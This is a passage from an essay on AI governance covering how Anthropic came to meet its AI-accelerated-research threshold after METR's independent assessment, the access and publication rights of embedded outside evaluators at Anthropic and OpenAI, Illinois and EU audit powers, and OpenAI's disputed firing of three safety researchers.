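Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a good test of who sets the category. METR thought the company's August 2026 risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. On 5 November METR estimated, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it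 based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

This fits the prediction, because Anthropic reached the higher category after outsiders had thought it plausible that it belonged there. The timing doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind, and a company determined to stay in the lower category could have kept arguing.

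Developers sometimes err towards caution instead, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent. A high rating can be good publicity, because it implies that the model is powerful. But both companies still released those models, so they gave up fairly little by being cautious. A tier that kept a finished model off the market for a year would be a better test of developers' caution, and self-assessment would be least trustworthy there.

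Giving the decision to governments wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. The EU moved quickly to ban tools that undress people after the Grok scandal, when there were many obvious victims and few people would defend the product. In the same set of amendments, it postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, which affect far more businesses. Drug policy is similar, in that governments put drugs whose users have little political influence in strict classes but are reluctant to raise taxes on alcohol. To predict whether a category will be too strict or too lenient, it probably helps more to know who a strict one would burden, and how much influence they have, than to know whether it covers drugs or AI.

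### What outside assessors can see and publish

Since October 2026, six METR staff have had access to Anthropic similar to that of its employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic likened them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The comparison is generous, because METR is there by agreement, while a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

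In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A report delayed by six months may describe a model that few people still use.

Even narrow redactions can remove the most important part of a report. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their research. That may be a good reason, since faster progress elsewhere is one of the dangers in question. But readers can see METR's conclusion and much less of the evidence they would need to check it. When ministers overrule the ACMD, by contrast, anyone can read the council's report and see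 what the ministers rejected.

Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If the auditors only check whether a developer followed its own policy, they could overlook a gap in the policy itself, such as Anthropic's missing cyber threshold.

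The European Commission has the strongest powers of any of these bodies. It can overrule a developer about its model's tier. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It has to protect trade secrets, so the public may see only part of what it finds. Its officials also have to know what to ask for because, unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, they don't work inside the company.

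### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Outside assessors depend on employees being willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

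The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI announced its agreement with METR about five weeks later.

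Johnson and OpenAI both said they had dismissed people for their conduct, not their opinions. But Nutt was an unpaid adviser with a university post, and he lost his role for criticising a policy in public. The OpenAI researchers were employees, and the dispute is about what they did with the company's information. Companies have legitimate secrets, including some that would be dangerous if leaked, so OpenAI's account isn't implausible.

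The OpenAI case is also much harder to check. Anyone could read Nutt's lecture and decide whether he had gone too far, but here an outsider would need to know what the researchers told METR and what the company's rules allowed them to tell it. OpenAI could make future disputes easier to settle by publishing those rules, so that its staff and its four assessors know in advance which conversations could get someone fired.
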